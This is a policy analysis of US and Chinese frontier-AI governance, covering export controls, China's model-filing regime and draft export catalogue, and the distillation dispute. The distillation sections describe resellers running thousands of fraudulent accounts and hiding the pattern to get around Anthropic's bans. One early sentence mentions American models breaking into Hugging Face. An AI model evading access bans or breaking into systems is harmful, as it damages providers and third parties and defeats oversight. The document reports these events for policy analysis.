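The administration mainly argues that the United States is safest if its models stay ahead. Bessent called the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are already using. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the June order as serving cyber defense and American leadership. CIA Director John Ratcliffe has compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, which implies that falling behind would be disastrous.

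A lead helps if defenders use it, because a bank with early access to an American model has some months to find and fix weaknesses in its own systems before attackers can download a similar model. The trusted partner scheme is a sensible way to use that time, but many organizations are slow to repair even known faults. A lead also doesn't protect anyone from the leader's own accidents, such as the July incident in which American models broke into Hugging Face.

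Supporters of tighter limits on China's access to chips, among whom Rhodium Group counts Anthropic, think the lead in AI will matter much more in a few years. Their main reason is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, and especially the possibility that models could do this without human help. They believe the country with the most computing power as this approaches may gain a decisive advantage, so Washington has only a short time to keep chips from China. They add that if self-improving AI is dangerous enough to justify slowing down, the United States can do so only if China does too. Huang and others reply that recursive self-improvement would be just another step in AI's development, and that denying China chips only pushes it to make its own.

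Rhodium Group estimated how much more computing power the US would have than Chinese companies under two policies. In one, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud providers. In the other, he stops remote access, chip smuggling and H200 sales to China.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if China struggles to make chips | 2030, if China succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
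| Managed access | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict denial | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict denial gives the US a much bigger compute advantage than the alternative policy if Chinese chipmaking disappoints, but by 2030 the difference is modest if Chinese chipmaking goes well. American policy therefore decides only part of the outcome. The value of a compute advantage is also uncertain. Kimi K2.5 roughly matched GPT-5 within months using far less compute. If followers can keep doing that, a twelvefold advantage would keep the leader only months ahead. If self-improvement makes the leader speed up faster than others can copy it, the same advantage could be decisive. Nobody has good evidence yet on which is more likely. Rhodium Group expects the administration to waver between the two policies.

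### Does denial send users to China?

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, argue that denying China access to US technology is self-defeating. They say that three years of chip controls did not create a lasting US lead, and may have narrowed the gap by forcing Chinese developers to build cheaper models and give them away. Their main figures come from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024, and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

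These figures measure tokens, not users or spending, and they exclude people who use ChatGPT directly and companies that buy straight from Anthropic or OpenAI. Developers who use OpenRouter can switch models easily, so they are probably unusually sensitive to price. A single customer running cheap agents all day can also produce more traffic than thousands of people asking questions. The 61% covers only the leading models, so it may not be directly comparable with the earlier 2%.

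Timing is a bigger problem for the argument. Graylin and Rosenwasser published on July 1, when American export controls on models were less than three weeks old, so those controls cannot explain most of a rise that began in 2024. Price and the freedom to download a model are more likely reasons. The chip controls may have contributed, as they suggest, but Chinese companies were renting and smuggling American chips throughout, so the record doesn't show what well-enforced controls would have done.

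They have better evidence on trust. The day after the directive, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that no border could cut off access to it. Japan's Sakana promoted a model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls." Neither company can have built its model that quickly in response to the directive, but both saw that the shutdown would help them sell it. A foreign government choosing a model for its hospitals now has to consider that it could suddenly lose access to an American one.

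Denying access by nationality also hurts the American companies. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70% of technical staff at leading labs were born abroad. The directive did not affect those who are now US citizens, but it would have kept many other engineers from working on their own company's best model.

*Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (Jamison, 2026) suggests a compromise in which the United States denies its most capable models to strategic rivals and sells them as widely as possible to everyone else. Each new user would give American developers more feedback and revenue, and make it harder for competitors to catch up. This seems the most sensible export policy for ordinary models, and it resembles the Action Plan. It is harder to apply to a model with dangerous abilities, because a rival can use a customer account in a friendly country to attack someone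 or distill the model.

### Criteria nobody outside can see

RUSI's objection to classified criteria would apply even if Washington's restrictions were wise. RUSI accepts that governments may need early access to powerful models. The European Union's AI Office can also demand access to a model and evaluate it, but its powers are set out in a published law. RUSI adds that without a common standard, each company has to negotiate alone. Anthropic was in an especially poor position to refuse because the administration had already blacklisted it after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

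The Fable 5 case supports RUSI's view. By one account, the government approved the model, banned it three days after release based on a report the public had not seen, and then restored it on terms agreed with one company. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set by law and based on technical facts.

BIS is already more open about its chip controls. Its November rule gives an exact threshold, and anyone can comment on it for 60 days. A data center in Malaysia can therefore work out whether its Chinese customers exceed the limit. But a Malaysian bank or an allied government that relies on an American model cannot similarly tell whether it could lose access. Washington could keep its test questions secret and still publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, the deadline for a decision, and an appeals process.

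## How does China control its frontier models?

China's government decides which models its public can use, but so far it has done little to keep Chinese models from foreigners. A company must pass a security assessment before it offers a chatbot in mainland China. Companies can also publish their models' weights for anyone in the world to download, and Beijing has encouraged them to. In October 2026 two ministries proposed export controls on the most capable models, though their draft would still let companies publish weights almost freely.

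### Approval before release

Since August 2023 the assessment has been compulsory for generative AI services that could sway public opinion or mobilize people, which covers almost any public chatbot. It works like this:

1. The developer tests its training data and the model's answers.
2. It sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.
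3. The provincial office reviews the file and passes it to the national one.
4. If the CAC accepts the filing, the service gets a number, which it must display, and can open to the public.

According to ITBear's guide to filing algorithms and large models (2026), a filing includes the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, the test questions and the keywords it blocks. Under technical rules from 2024, at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of test questions on forbidden subjects but no more than 5% of harmless ones, so a developer can't pass by making it refuse everything.

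This filing, as the law calls it, works much like a license and mostly concerns speech. The rules cover calls to overthrow the government, separatism, pornography, discrimination and breaches of privacy. They do not limit a model's hacking ability, and they do not apply to models that a company keeps in its laboratory or offers only abroad.

The police have found problems even with models that passed the filing process. According to ITHome's *Cyber Police Report on 2026 Inspections of Large AI Models* (2026), the Ministry of Public Security inspected these models and found training data problems at more than 60% of companies. Over 200 AI services lacked the network protections that Chinese law requires. The police also complained that safeguards mostly correct what models say and give no verifiable control over the models themselves.

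Officials have begun to worry about risks beyond speech. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), voluntary guidance from the national committee on cybersecurity standards, warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale. It also warns that models are starting to speed up their own improvement, perhaps beyond what people can foresee or control.

### Why Beijing backs open weights

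*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes China's support for open weights as a deliberate response to its constraints, mainly a shortage of computing power. Leading Chinese AI founders think this shortage leaves the country about two years behind the United States. A company short of chips cannot serve the whole world through an API, but people who download a model run it on their own computers. Chinese chipmakers can also optimize their chips for open models.

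Companies also have commercial reasons to release their model weights. A foreign bank that would not send its data to China may be willing to run a Chinese model on its own machines, and some people who try a free model later pay for the hosted version.

Beijing gains influence when other countries adopt Chinese open-weight models. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, expected the wide adoption of these models to change which countries rely on whose technology. This reliance is weaker than reliance on an American API, because Beijing cannot switch off a downloaded model. But engineers who have built a hospital's software around one company's models will probably consider that company's next model first.

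A country that is behind also loses less by giving its models away than the leader would. While American companies have better models, a rival learns little from the best Chinese weights. If China caught up, publishing its best weights would give away any lead it gained, and Beijing might become less enthusiastic about open releases.

### Turning down the H200

Beijing has restricted its companies' purchases of American chips, even though unrestricted purchases would help them build stronger models sooner. In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. After Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200, Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs authorities had told customs agents not to let it in. Later that month Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch for ByteDance,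 Alibaba and Tencent.

Chinese companies had still ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips by November, most likely because Beijing puts its own chip industry ahead of a few months' progress in models. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers need large customers, and they lose sales when companies like Alibaba buy H200s instead. Washington has also changed its chip export policy several times, so a company that builds its data centers around Nvidia chips could find itself cut off again.

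The sacrifice was smaller than it looks, however, because Chinese companies could rent American chips in other countries. The American rule of November 2026 makes renting them much harder. If Beijing still discourages H200 purchases after the rule takes full effect, that will be better evidence that it is willing to slow its own developers for the sake of independence.

### The Manus order

Beijing has been much stricter about selling a company than about publishing a model. Manus, an AI agent built by a Chinese startup, became famous in spring 2025. That summer the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. According to Rong (2026), in *China's “AI Ban” Shakes the World*, several Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026 the office that reviews foreign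 investment for security risks prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it had ended the deal and was independent again.

Meta was buying the software that turns a model into a useful agent, and the people who knew how to build it, rather than frontier weights, since Manus had relied largely on other companies' models, including Anthropic's. Researchers at Fudan University's development institute mocked Manus for going abroad by "taking a bath," meaning that it had tried to wash off its Chinese origins in Singapore. Beijing's position was that it could still control the technology after the company moved its headquarters.

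New rules have since broadened that position. State Council provisions in force since July 1 extend the controls on technology exports to technology that leaves China as part of an investment abroad, according to *China's Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026* by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun.

### The meetings of summer 2026

Reports that Beijing might also restrict models appeared that month. According to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026), the Financial Times reported on July 21 that regulators were asking Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) how to limit transfers of advanced technology overseas. The commerce ministry led the talks, which had begun in June. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* adds that the state planning agency was involved, that the talks covered both open and closed models,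 and that officials had decided nothing.

The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Gradient Flow traced the only written proposal to a roundtable of legal scholars, which had no official standing. By August, Cheung and Wang thought Beijing was converging on a scheme with three tiers:

| Kind of model | Treatment in the tiered scheme |
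| --- | --- |
| Basic | Free release |
| Frontier | Security review before release |
| Most sensitive | Use only within China |

A security review for every frontier release would have been a large change for companies such as Moonshot, whose main appeal abroad is that anyone can download their best models. The ministries' October draft kept the idea of tiers but was much less restrictive on open weights.

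### Announcement No. 48

On October 16 the commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48 (Ministry of Commerce, 2026). It does two separate things, which much of the early coverage treated as one.

China's ministries have proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with permission. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The public could comment on the proposal until November 15.

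Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains that, under the catalogue, companies may not export prohibited technologies, need a license to export restricted ones, and can export any others freely once they register the contract. The draft would prohibit 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict 26.

The announcement also created a duty that took effect the same day. Until the revised catalogue is in force, a company must register with the commerce ministry before exporting any technology on the draft list. This applies when the company:

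- transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling a patent;
- licenses technology held in China for use abroad;
- comes under the ownership or control of a foreign party, if it owns the technology;
- receives a notice from the ministry telling it to register for some other reason.

The company reports who is sending and receiving the technology, the destination, the intended use and the expected price. Exports already under way must also be reported. The announcement describes no approval step, so for now the ministry collects information. Companies must determine for themselves whether their technology is on the list. Under the item on foreign control, the ministry would learn of a sale like that of Manus before it went through, at least if the seller complied.

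The proposal does not appear to have become law yet. On November 2, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed, and no final catalogue seems to have followed by early December. So the registration duty is probably the only part in force.

### What the draft would restrict

Rong gives the tests for large models from the draft's annex. A model's core technology would be restricted if it meets any one of these:

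- training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP;
- at least 2 trillion parameters;
- world-leading capability, meaning a place in the global top ten.

The compute figure matches the one in Biden's abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. The more unusual ranking test can catch a model trained with relatively little compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters, too few for the second test, but Rong counts it in the global top ten. But leaderboards disagree, and a model could fall out of the top ten because American companies released better ones, even though it was just as dangerous as before.

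The draft would restrict models that are trained on China's "important data" and used to provide a service, and it would prohibit models trained on its "core data." Both are legal categories for information that affects national security. *What Is the “Chinese AI Ban” About?*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, says that even small models would be covered.

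DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) also examines the separate tests for AI agents. According to Rong, an agent technology would be restricted if, for instance, it can split a task into at least 20 linked steps and complete 90% of them, or choose correctly among 200 outside tools 90% of the time. These thresholds are not very high by late-2026 standards. The technology would move to the prohibited list if the agent is built mainly for critical infrastructure, defense or core government work and performs well enough.

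The other AI items include chip design and the fast connections that let thousands of chips work together. For cybersecurity, the draft would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find vulnerabilities.

### What it leaves out

In CCTV News's *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on Revising the Catalogue* (2026), the ministry explains that the controls apply only when restricted technology moves from China to another country. When a foreigner uses a restricted model through an API, an app, a website or a software subscription, no license is needed because the weights stay with the provider. The controls also exclude small versions that run on a user's own device.

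Technology that is already public is exempt. The ministry promises an automatic license for technology that a company wants to make public, and says the company could export it almost immediately after reporting it. Automatic licenses would also be available to Chinese companies that build and run their own data centers abroad, have chips made abroad, or do joint research using foreign resources. These exceptions cover areas where Chinese AI still depends on other countries, so strict rules there would have hurt China first.

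### Kimi K3 as an example

At 2.8 trillion parameters, Moonshot's Kimi K3 exceeds the 2-trillion mark and would be restricted on that ground alone. Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, names it and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as above the mark.

It probably falls short of the compute threshold, for which only active parameters count. Suppose, purely for illustration, that K3 has 100 billion of them. To reach 10^26 FLOP, Moonshot would have needed about 170 trillion training tokens:

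10^26 ÷ (6 × 10^11) ≈ 1.7 × 10^14

That is almost five times what Epoch AI's estimate implies for Alibaba's 2025 model. The parameter test counts all of a model's parameters, so it covers large, sparse models that the compute test misses.

What happens next depends on what Moonshot wants to do with the model.

| Moonshot's plan | Treatment under the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Sell API access to a company in Brazil | Not covered |
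| Leave K3's published weights online | Not covered, because they are already public |
| Publish the weights of a new model this size | Automatic license |
| Run an unpublished version on its own cloud abroad | Covered, but can get an automatic license |
| Install an unpublished version on a customer's servers abroad | Ordinary license |
| Sell the underlying technology to a foreign company | Ordinary license |

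The controls would therefore change almost nothing for K3, whose weights are public. They would matter more for Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which also has more than 2 trillion parameters but whose weights Baidu has kept private. Baidu could still sell access from China, but it would need a license to install the model at a Saudi bank, for example.

### Releases since October

Registration does not seem to have slowed companies down. On October 22, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and had already published models openly and licensed them for use abroad. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people outside China were already using DeepSeek, so registration did not open foreign markets to it. Registration did give the government a record of the transfer.

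The account was meant to calm fears that China was becoming more closed, so its two smooth cases may have been chosen for that purpose. But other releases fit the account. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that week that Z.ai's new model was available to download, and Kimi K3.1 Pro also came out after registration began.

Companies have some reason to worry about the next stage. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that the ministries had adjusted the AI items as the technology changed and accepted many of the industry's suggestions. The lawyers now wanted clearer instructions on how to comply. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), noted that registration also covers cross-border investments and corporate deals, which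 many people would not consider technology exports.

### What is Beijing trying to achieve?

The ministry says that the change is routine, that it has revised the catalogue many times since 2001, and that the new items are not aimed at any country. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) cites Chinese analysts who add that China used to import most of its technology and now exports a good deal, so it needs rules for both. Officials began work on the draft in the first half of 2026, so it was not a hasty reply to the American chip rule of November. The official account is true but incomplete, because past revisions were not always routine. In August 2020, two weeks after Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the ministries added recommendation algorithms to the catalogue, which gave Beijing a say in the sale.

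The ministry promises easier exports to members of WAICO, which China initiated, so the claim that no country is singled out also needs qualification. This preference weakens the contrast Yuyuan Tantian draws between China's measurable thresholds and what it describes as an American habit of sorting countries into friends and rivals.

Another explanation is safety. The ministry says it wants to keep AI under human control and stop criminals and other hostile groups from getting tools that could attack critical systems. The ban on exporting malware generators fits this explanation, but the rest of the draft fits it poorly, because a hacker in another country could use a restricted model through its API or download the weights after an automatic license. The draft's strictness also depends on where officials draw the line between a hacking tool and a general model that can hack well. The draft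 would become far stricter, with no change to its text, if they decided that a frontier model's ability to find vulnerabilities made it a restricted technology of its own, or that its skill with malware put it on the prohibited list.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the controls as a way to hold on to tools that Beijing considers vital to national security and its competition with Washington. Rong similarly writes of "core national assets." The ranking test supports this reading because it restricts models for being among the world's best, not for anything harmful they can do. So does the ministry's plan to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced. An obvious objection is that the controls would still let developers give these assets away. Caixin's *China to Restrict or Ban Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026) reports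 that models above 2 trillion parameters would be restricted, but that future open releases would get automatic licenses.

The draft claims broad authority over the publication of models but uses little of it. The best explanation seems to be that the controls are meant for later, since Chinese companies and Beijing both gain from openness at present. A company that must register or obtain a license before publishing has accepted that the state has a say in the decision. If a Chinese model ever took a clear lead, the ministry could stop granting licenses automatically without needing a new law.

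The same authority would be useful in negotiations. The draft appeared about three weeks after Xi's visit to the United States, where the two governments agreed to cut some tariffs and start talks on AI. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator quoted by China Money Network, thought the draft showed how fragile the trade truce was and that Washington might retaliate. Beijing set a precedent in October 2025, when it announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, then suspended them within weeks as part of a deal with Trump. Those controls gave Beijing leverage because American factories could not easily do without rare earths. A threat to withhold Kimi or Qwen would worry Washington much less, because American companies have better models than China's. It would be more worrying for the countries and startups that have built on Chinese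 models, which are the customers Beijing has been trying to win.

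## Where do the American and Chinese positions conflict?

The hardest conflicts between the United States and China are over who gets advanced chips and whether Chinese companies may train on the output of American models. The two governments are closer in practice than in their speeches. China talks about AI as something to share, but it has drafted controls on exporting it. The United States tries to sell its technology to most of the world, even though it talks about AI as a race to win.

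### National advantage or public good

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. China's action plan, published the same month, described AI as an "international public good." A year later, Xi told a Shanghai conference that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" rather than one country's solo (Ma and Zhang, 2026, *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC*).

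Economists define a public good as something that nobody can be kept from using and that doesn't run out as more people use it. Published model weights come close to this, but chips and models sold through an API don't. Beijing's phrase therefore suits the models that Chinese companies already give away, but it fits poorly with the October draft, under which a place in the global top ten would be enough to restrict a model's export.

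American policy is also more generous than talk of dominance suggests. In the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), science adviser Kratsios offers partner countries American technology that they can build on while keeping sensitive data at home. But according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the export program is meant to keep the United States dominant by getting the world to adopt American technology and standards. Both governments want other countries to build on their products, and they compete mainly on price and terms.

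### Safety, access and the UN

The conflict is only partly between an American priority on safety and a Chinese priority on equal access. Xi stresses access. Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) quotes him urging help for developing countries to prevent "new historical injustice in AI." He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept," presumably a reference to American chip controls, although Beijing cites national security for its own export controls.

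The Trump administration has mostly played down the gravest risks. At the UN in 2025, Kratsios described existential risk from AI as an "ideological fixation," according to CSIS. The Americans who put safety first tend to work at AI companies, and Beijing distrusts them too. When Amodei called for a slowdown in a September 2026 essay, he also wanted to keep the chip restrictions on China. China's foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition," and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook," according to ABC News. That was harsh, but it is hard to persuade China to join a slowdown if the same proposal would set it further behind.

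The American and Chinese governments differ widely in what they say about the UN's role in AI governance. Xi wants it to have an important role, while Kratsios argues in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that AI governance should serve the needs of particular people "and so it must be local." But China founded WAICO outside the UN and discusses its most sensitive AI problems directly with Washington, and neither government has offered to let UN inspectors into its laboratories. The two governments still disagree over who else gets a say, because China can find many allies among developing countries at the UN, while Washington has more influence where chips and market access matter.

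### Open weights

According to Xinhua, people had downloaded China's open models more than 10 billion times by July 2026, which Beijing presents as a benefit to the world. Washington's view of open models depends on which country made them. Bessent warns about dangerous Chinese models, but in September he also said the United States needed more open-source models to counter China, according to ABC News.

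The deeper disagreement is within the United States, over whether to publish the most capable models at all. China has had less public argument about this. If either government decided that models with a particular ability were too dangerous to publish, it would have reason to want the other to do the same.

### What the American companies disclosed

Distillation became a political issue after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. R1 was an open-weight model that seemed to reason about as well as OpenAI's o1 and reportedly cost roughly $6 million to train. OpenAI soon began complaining privately that DeepSeek had trained on output from OpenAI's models.

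In February 2026 three American companies went further. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work and had found new ways to disguise its requests, according to Taipei Times (2026). Google reported similar attempts to extract Gemini's abilities, as Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) recounts. The most detailed account was Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges, meaning a request and its answer. Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba that June. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from a Washington think tank, gives the combined figures:

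| Company | Exchanges with Claude, at least | Main targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Coding, use of software tools |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | AI agents, coding, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access from resellers that spread requests over many accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed in ordinary customers' requests to hide the pattern. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

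The requests were designed to produce training data. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which teaches a model more than the answer alone. It also had Claude grade answers to provide rewards for reinforcement learning. During its campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

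These are one company's allegations about its competitors. Anthropic says it traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff, but it has not published the underlying records.

### From complaint to government policy

The US government took up the companies' case in April. A House committee advanced a bill that would create a public list of offenders and let the president impose sanctions on them. The next day, Kratsios signed a memo promising to help companies defend themselves. The State Department then reportedly sent Beijing a formal message, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

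In July, the two governments met in Chengdu and discussed distillation, here the use of American AI models to train Chinese ones. US Commerce Department officials warned that some of this activity could amount to intellectual property theft. Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation.

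On September 8 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese developers. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the Chinese government probably knew what the companies were doing. They accepted that distillation can be legitimate, but called these campaigns "malicious" and said they were the core of the companies' development strategy. They advised American developers to share intelligence and to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. The altered answers could degrade service for innocent customers whose requests look suspicious.

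China's commerce ministry replied the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson calls distillation "a neutral technical means" that American companies use too, and accuses Washington of double standards. The ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the US acted against Chinese companies, but said it was still willing to hold constructive talks.

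### How much did distillation narrow the gap?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying distillation was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Chinese developers have used American models' output, and some have published papers about it. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and built 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's models. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

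The security agencies' evidence for the larger claim has timing problems. They say that DeepSeek collected data for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025 from models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But both of those models came out after mid-2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But before July, when Moonshot released K3, Fable 5 had been publicly available for only three days, which left little time to collect the data and train on it. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 as a source of training data.

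Lambert had tried to estimate the effect of the earlier campaigns in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. For Anthropic's original figure, this gives roughly

16 million × 10,000 to 25,000 = 160 billion to 400 billion tokens

The American open model Olmo 3, which Lambert worked on, used about 20 billion tokens in the stage of training where a model learns from example answers. So the campaigns could have supplied enough data to improve a model noticeably, although most of it went to MiniMax. Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect.

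Labs that use distillation also still have to do much of the training themselves. Distillation can show a model what good reasoning looks like, but in most reinforcement learning the model has to improve by making its own attempts, which takes a lot of computing power. Lambert thinks distillation matters less as this stage of training grows. Beren (2026) similarly argues in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that losing access to American models would not massively hamper Chinese labs.

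The timing does not show whether distillation helped Chinese labs narrow the gap with American ones. By SCSP's reading of Epoch AI's capability chart, the gap between the countries fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025. The agencies date the alleged distillation campaigns from "at least late 2024," so much of the narrowing may have come before them. The gap then grew to about 9 points by November 2025, while the alleged campaigns were under way. But Chinese labs may have distilled American models earlier without anyone noticing, and the gap might have grown faster without distillation.

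Distillation probably saved some Chinese companies time and money, especially on coding and agents, but it probably was not the main reason they caught up. Just Security, which favors sanctions, concedes that the public record does not show how important distillation was to any one lab.

### Theft or containment

No clear legal precedent establishes whether training on a competitor's output infringes its intellectual property. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the practice in their terms of service, but breaking a contract is not necessarily theft. The complaint about fake accounts is stronger, because using them is deceptive whether or not the training infringes intellectual property.

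China's charge of double standards is partly fair. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) points out that the American company Cursor built a coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and at first promoted it without saying so. Cursor was reusing published weights, though, which is not distillation. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* describes a closer parallel, in which the American lab Thinking Machines used data generated by Kimi K2.5 to start training its own model to follow examples. This was distillation, but Moonshot allowed it.

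American developers also trained on other people's work without permission. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books. After Anthropic accused Chinese firms of distillation in February, Musk asked, "How dare they steal the stuff Anthropic stole from human coders??" His own company, xAI, has made the same accusation, according to Mahmood (2026). This doesn't excuse the use of fake accounts, but it makes it harder for American companies to object on moral grounds.

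The choice of word matters for cooperation because each implies a different response. If distillation is theft, Washington should punish the companies, and Just Security proposes blacklisting them first and freezing their assets if they persist. If the accusation is a pretext for containment, Beijing should retaliate, perhaps by restricting minerals that American factories need. Almost any agreement on frontier models would require safety staff at the companies involved to work together, so Just Security would exempt safety talks from the blacklist.

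The two governments could avoid the argument over theft by dealing only with fraudulent access. Beijing would not have to concede that distillation is wrong to act against resellers in China that use fake accounts. American companies would still have to stop resellers elsewhere.

### Is China racing to general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI at least as capable as people across all kinds of mental work. A common view is that American labs are racing to build AGI while China wants useful AI in factories, hospitals and offices. Luong (2026) details this view in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In Luong's account, American labs rely on ever larger models to make progress, while China spreads cheap open models through its industry, where their use produces data that can improve later models.

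Translation adds to the confusion. Chinese policy documents use a term that English speakers often translate as "AGI", but Luong explains that the term means broadly capable AI, not necessarily AI with human-level intelligence. A Chinese plan to develop "AGI" may therefore be much less ambitious than an American reader expects.

Luong reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure and equipment in 2025, while China's main cloud providers spent less than $40 billion, though another estimate put the Chinese figure at up to $98 billion. The largest American training run Luong lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 33 times as much compute as the largest Chinese one. But China is short of chips, and Luong leaves open whether it prefers its strategy or adopted it out of necessity.

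Chinese leaders' statements suggest that China focuses on AI applications by preference. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI development should be strongly oriented toward applications. A government plan that August aimed for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2025 that there was little evidence that the Chinese state was racing to AGI. Beijing's reluctance to buy H200 chips also fits this view, since a government that expected a decisive breakthrough soon would probably want every chip it could get.

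Other evidence suggests that China is pursuing AGI. The Politburo called for attention to general AI in 2023, DeepSeek's founder has said his goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive said in 2025 that the company was working toward superintelligence. The commission that published Luong's paper had urged Congress in 2024 to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. China could also have a secret program, although one on the American scale would need chips and data centers that are hard to hide.

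The two governments look more alike than the usual comparison between American companies and the Chinese government suggests, since both want wide adoption of AI at home and abroad. The companies also look more alike, since several in each country want to build AGI. Beijing probably wants its companies close enough to the frontier to respond to a breakthrough, without basing its strategy on one happening. It could change that strategy quickly if AI began to speed up its own development.

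### Where practice has converged

Both governments now review models before release and claim the power to restrict their transfer abroad, so officials on both sides have to decide which abilities make a model sensitive. China's review is compulsory for public chatbots and mostly concerns speech, while the American review is voluntary and concerns hacking. The two governments could still compare some of their methods without revealing how anyone trains a model.

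Although the two countries have similar controls, they still conflict over chips. Washington withholds advanced chips to slow Chinese developers, and Beijing would not accept that however it was worded. The conflict over distillation may be less permanent, because China's view that the technique is neutral suits a country whose companies are behind. If Chinese models took the lead and American companies began copying them through an API, Beijing might begin to object to distillation.

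## Why does rivalry make agreement hard, and when does it not?

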